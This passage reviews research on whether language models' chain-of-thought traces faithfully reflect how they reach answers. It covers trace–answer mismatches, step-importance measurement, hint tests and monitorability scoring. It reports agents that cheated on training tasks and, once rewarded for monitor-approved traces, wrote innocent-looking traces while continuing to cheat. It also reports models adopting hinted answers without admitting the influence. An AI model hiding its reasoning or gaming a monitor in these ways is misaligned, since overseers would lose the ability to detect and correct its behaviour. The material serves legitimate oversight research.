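A trace can even end with a different answer from the one the model gives. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models questions and then challenged their answers eight times without offering new evidence. In one case, Qwen3-32B had correctly chosen option C on a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. After the challenge "Are you sure?", its trace went through the options again and ended with C, but its reply gave D.

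Li and colleagues took each question that a model first got right and later got wrong, and checked whether the trace in the first wrong reply still reached the right answer. They ran Qwen3-32B with its separate thinking mode on and off. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Question set | Thinking mode | First wrong replies | Trace still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | On | 67 | 34 (51%) |
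| MT-Consistency | Off | 179 | 23 (13%) |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 82 | 12 (15%) |

Judging by the counts, separate reasoning seems to have a milder effect than Li and colleagues imply when they conclude that it creates the gap between trace and answer. With thinking mode on, mismatches, in which the trace reached the right answer but the reply was wrong, rose from 35 to 54, while other wrong replies fell from 226 to 53. Mismatches became a larger percentage of wrong replies mainly because thinking prevented most of the cases in which the trace had also failed to reach the right answer.

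A language model decided what each trace concluded, so its verdicts needed checking. GPT-4o reread 100 of the mismatches and found the same conclusion in 86, no clear conclusion in 13 and a different one in 1. Evidence from other models is limited. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern, but on only 31 wrong replies.

A grader that reads only the trace would pass the tonsil example, even though the user received a wrong answer. Comparing the trace's conclusion with the reply would catch the mismatch but wouldn't show which to trust. When Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its reply to match the trace, this did more harm than good on both sets of multiple-choice questions. On MT-Consistency, it changed 13% of the affected replies from wrong to right and 56% from right to wrong.

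### Which steps change the outcome

Even when the trace and the answer agree, some steps may have had no effect. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step and tested whether graders could recognise the important ones. They stopped a trace at each step and had the same model continue from there 50 times. The importance of a step, which they call its *advantage*, is

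*A* = *Q* − *V*,

where *V* is the share of continuations that reach the trace's final answer when the model continues from just before the step, and *Q* is the share when it continues from just after.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which had no effect on the share. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the share rose from about 52% to 94%, because this led it to find a wrong sign. The two steps look about equally important to someone reading the trace.

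Du and colleagues call a step *consequential* if they are at least 95% confident that it changes the share by more than 10 percentage points. In the main test, which used mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, only 1.8% of the steps were consequential. The researchers asked four Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to rate the importance of each step. The models did better than chance, but even the best scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed.

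The researchers then trained critics on the measured values. The table shows how many of the steps that the critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential. Even a perfect ranking of the steps by importance would score below 100%, because the measured values are only estimates from 50 continuations. The last row gives the approximate limit.

| | Final answer wrong | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
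| Random choice | about 2% | about 2% |
| Trained critics | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 61–62% | 72% |

The critics mostly failed on traces with right answers. They did better on traces with wrong answers, perhaps because the consequential step was often the one that stated the answer, which is easy to recognise. Qwen3-1.7B is a very small model, and stronger graders might do better, but the result is a reason not to trust a grader that picks out a step as the one where a model "realised" the solution.

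Advantage can also understate a step's importance. If a model would work out part of a problem correctly every time, the step that does so has an advantage of zero, even though the answer may depend on it. For the same reason, Du and colleagues go too far in concluding that, with thinking mode on, more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. Turning it on raised the share of traces in which the right answer was likely from the first step onwards, from 24% to 61%. But the continuations also contain reasoning, so the figures show only that the model reliably reaches the right answer, not that it could do so without writing anything.

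The measure is more revealing when something outside the reasoning determines the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most readers had judged the author to be in the wrong. Adding a prompt cue that suggested the opposite verdict raised the model's agreement with that verdict from 37% to 95%. It also lowered the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. With the cue, the model was almost certain to give the suggested verdict, and the reasoning it wrote usually had little effect on that verdict.

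### What happens after a corrupted step

Another way to test a step is to alter it. Von Recum and colleagues, whose error-location scores appeared earlier, altered traces from nine open reasoning models. They cut each trace at one of five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, inserting a false mathematical fact, replacing a step with text from Wikipedia or paraphrasing everything up to the cut. The model then continued its own altered trace eight times, and the researchers counted the model as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

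The models nearly always recovered, although the smallest did worse. Several of the strongest stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. The models often made the repair in writing. After a false claim about multiplying by 9, for instance, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. Expressions of doubt became more common just after most of the changes and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. The recovery therefore doesn't show that the models get their answers without using the trace.

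The wording of the trace also affected the outcome. Paraphrasing kept the content but removed many expressions of doubt, and it reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, including inserting false facts. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter traces after the paraphrase. In a separate test on logic problems, the researchers inserted an unrelated passage early in the trace. Adding the word "Wait" after the passage raised the models' recovery rate by about 20 percentage points. These effects would not occur if the trace had no influence on the answer.

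The results do show that a model can usually reach the answer without any one particular step. The researchers used only problems that all nine models had already solved, and left the question and most of the earlier steps in place, so a model could often work out the damaged part again. A grader therefore can't infer from an error in the middle of a trace that the answer is wrong, or from a good step that the answer depended on it. A wrong step might do more harm on problems at the limit of a model's ability.

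Silent corrections are stronger evidence of reasoning outside the text. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so the model must have obtained 13 in a way the trace doesn't show.

### Tests in which the researcher knows the influence

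Experts can usually tell whether a step is valid by reading it, but they can't tell from reading alone whether it influenced the answer, because a trace written to justify an answer may look the same as one that produced it. Correct verdicts on faithfulness are therefore much rarer than correct verdicts on validity.

Researchers get around this by introducing the influence themselves. They ask a question once normally and once with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they infer that the hint influenced it, and a grader checks whether the trace mentions this influence. In 2025 tests by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

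In these tests the influence is known, but a grader must still decide what counts as admitting it. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces from 12 open models, all from cases where the model had switched to the hinted answer. A keyword search counted 74.4% of the traces as faithful, a combination of keywords and a panel of three language models counted 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 69.7%. The 74.4% figure is doubtful because the paper's results for the separate kinds of hint imply about 82% for the keyword search.

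The methods disagreed most about hints in the form of someone's opinion. The combined method counted 97.3% of these traces as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. The combined method alone accepted 883 traces, and Claude alone accepted 2. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, which means agreement was barely above chance. The choice of method also changed the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the combined method and seventh under Claude.

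In a typical dispute, the trace mentions the professor's suggestion of B, analyses the chemistry and then says that it "also" arrives at B. The keyword search accepts this trace because it mentions the hint, while Claude rejects it because it presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible. The mention is useful to someone looking for possible influences, but the trace is misleading as an explanation of the answer, because the model had chosen a different option without the hint.

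Different definitions don't explain all the disagreement. According to the companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), the panel and Claude received the same prompt, which asked whether the trace depended on the hint or merely mentioned it. Neither study had human labels, so nobody can say which method was more accurate. The companion study checked the graders against each other instead, which can't detect errors they share.

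Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared their grader with human labels on 100 traces. Their published rates imply that 16 of these traces admitted the hint's influence. Their grader, gpt-oss-20b, found 5 of the 16 and wrongly counted 9 other traces as admissions. GPT-4o found 4 and wrongly counted 1. A grader that always answered "not admitted" would have been 84% accurate, compared with 80% for gpt-oss-20b and 87% for GPT-4o.

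### Whether leaving out the hint makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava also question what the hint test measures. They argue that a written explanation has to leave things out, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. They sampled many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 acknowledged a professor's hint. That chance reached almost 90% for the small model Gemma 3 4B. Extra samples made little difference for hints in the question's metadata or in visual markers. Sampling several traces could therefore help expose some influences, but a user who reads only one may still miss them.

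They then tested whether traces that don't mention the hint pass on its influence. They took a trace that the model had written with the hint, attached it to the question without the hint, and calculated

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*),

where *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, *x* is the question without the hint, *c*ₕ is the trace written with the hint and *c* is the trace written without it. For a professor's hint, the effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The traces were therefore not just added to an answer that was already fixed.

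This is a good argument against the claim that such traces have no effect on the answer, but it is less useful for detecting hidden influences. A hint can act through the trace by skewing the argument towards the hinted answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model reinterpreted an electrical path as a physical path that had to stay clear. That trace affects the answer, but a reader would see only a strange argument, not the hint behind it. A grader checking validity might flag the argument without finding out why the model made it.

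### Measuring readability instead

Google DeepMind researchers considered faithfulness impossible to measure directly, so they measured two other qualities of a trace instead. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides a prompt for a language model to score each quality from 0 to 4. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the text, and *coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A complete solution in German to a question in English scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

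They first tested the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on altered versions of a good solution to a chemistry problem, which were harder to read or had steps missing. The grader gave the scores they expected, but they had revised its prompt using these same examples, so this was not an independent test. They then damaged a larger set of traces automatically, for example by encoding the text or removing an important step, and the relevant score fell as it should. These checks show that the grader detects obvious damage, but not how often it misses natural gaps. Mittal and Arike found that graders can miss a large amount of missing reasoning.

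On correctly solved hard problems, five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 97% and 100% for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage. A different grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave similar scores. But a clear and complete argument would get full marks even if the model had written it to justify an answer it had already chosen. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't measure faithfulness, and they advise against using them as a training reward.

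### Whether hard tasks force the reasoning into the text

Emmons and colleagues used hard problems because they expect traces to be more informative on them. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it writes. If a task needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The trace is then part of the computation, so a model planning a complicated deception would have to do some of the planning where a monitor can read it.

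Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that traces could reveal when AI agents were cheating on their training tasks. But when the researchers also rewarded the agents for traces that a monitor approved, the agents learned to write innocent-looking traces and continued to cheat. The argument from necessity shows only that a model must write something, which may be unreadable or dishonest. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which models that were allowed to write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, solved problems they had previously failed.

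Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a trace as an explanation without further checks. A model processes information along many paths at once, but a trace describes one sequence of steps and may leave out paths that affected the answer. They worry that other researchers overlook this. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, they found that 217 had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the traces were unfaithful, including 14 of 35 papers on medicine. GPT-4o made the initial classification from excerpts, so the overall count depends on a language-model grader, although Barez and colleagues also checked the medical papers by hand.

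The two positions overlap. Barez and colleagues accept that traces may be part of the computation on hard tasks and recommend continuing to use them for monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful. Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of influence in mind. A model can adopt a professor's answer without any written reasoning, so in hint tests it can easily leave the real cause out of its trace. A long plan to deceive someone is more likely to need written steps, so a grader that reads traces has a better chance of detecting such a plan than of detecting a simple bias, as long as training hasn't taught the model to disguise its reasoning.
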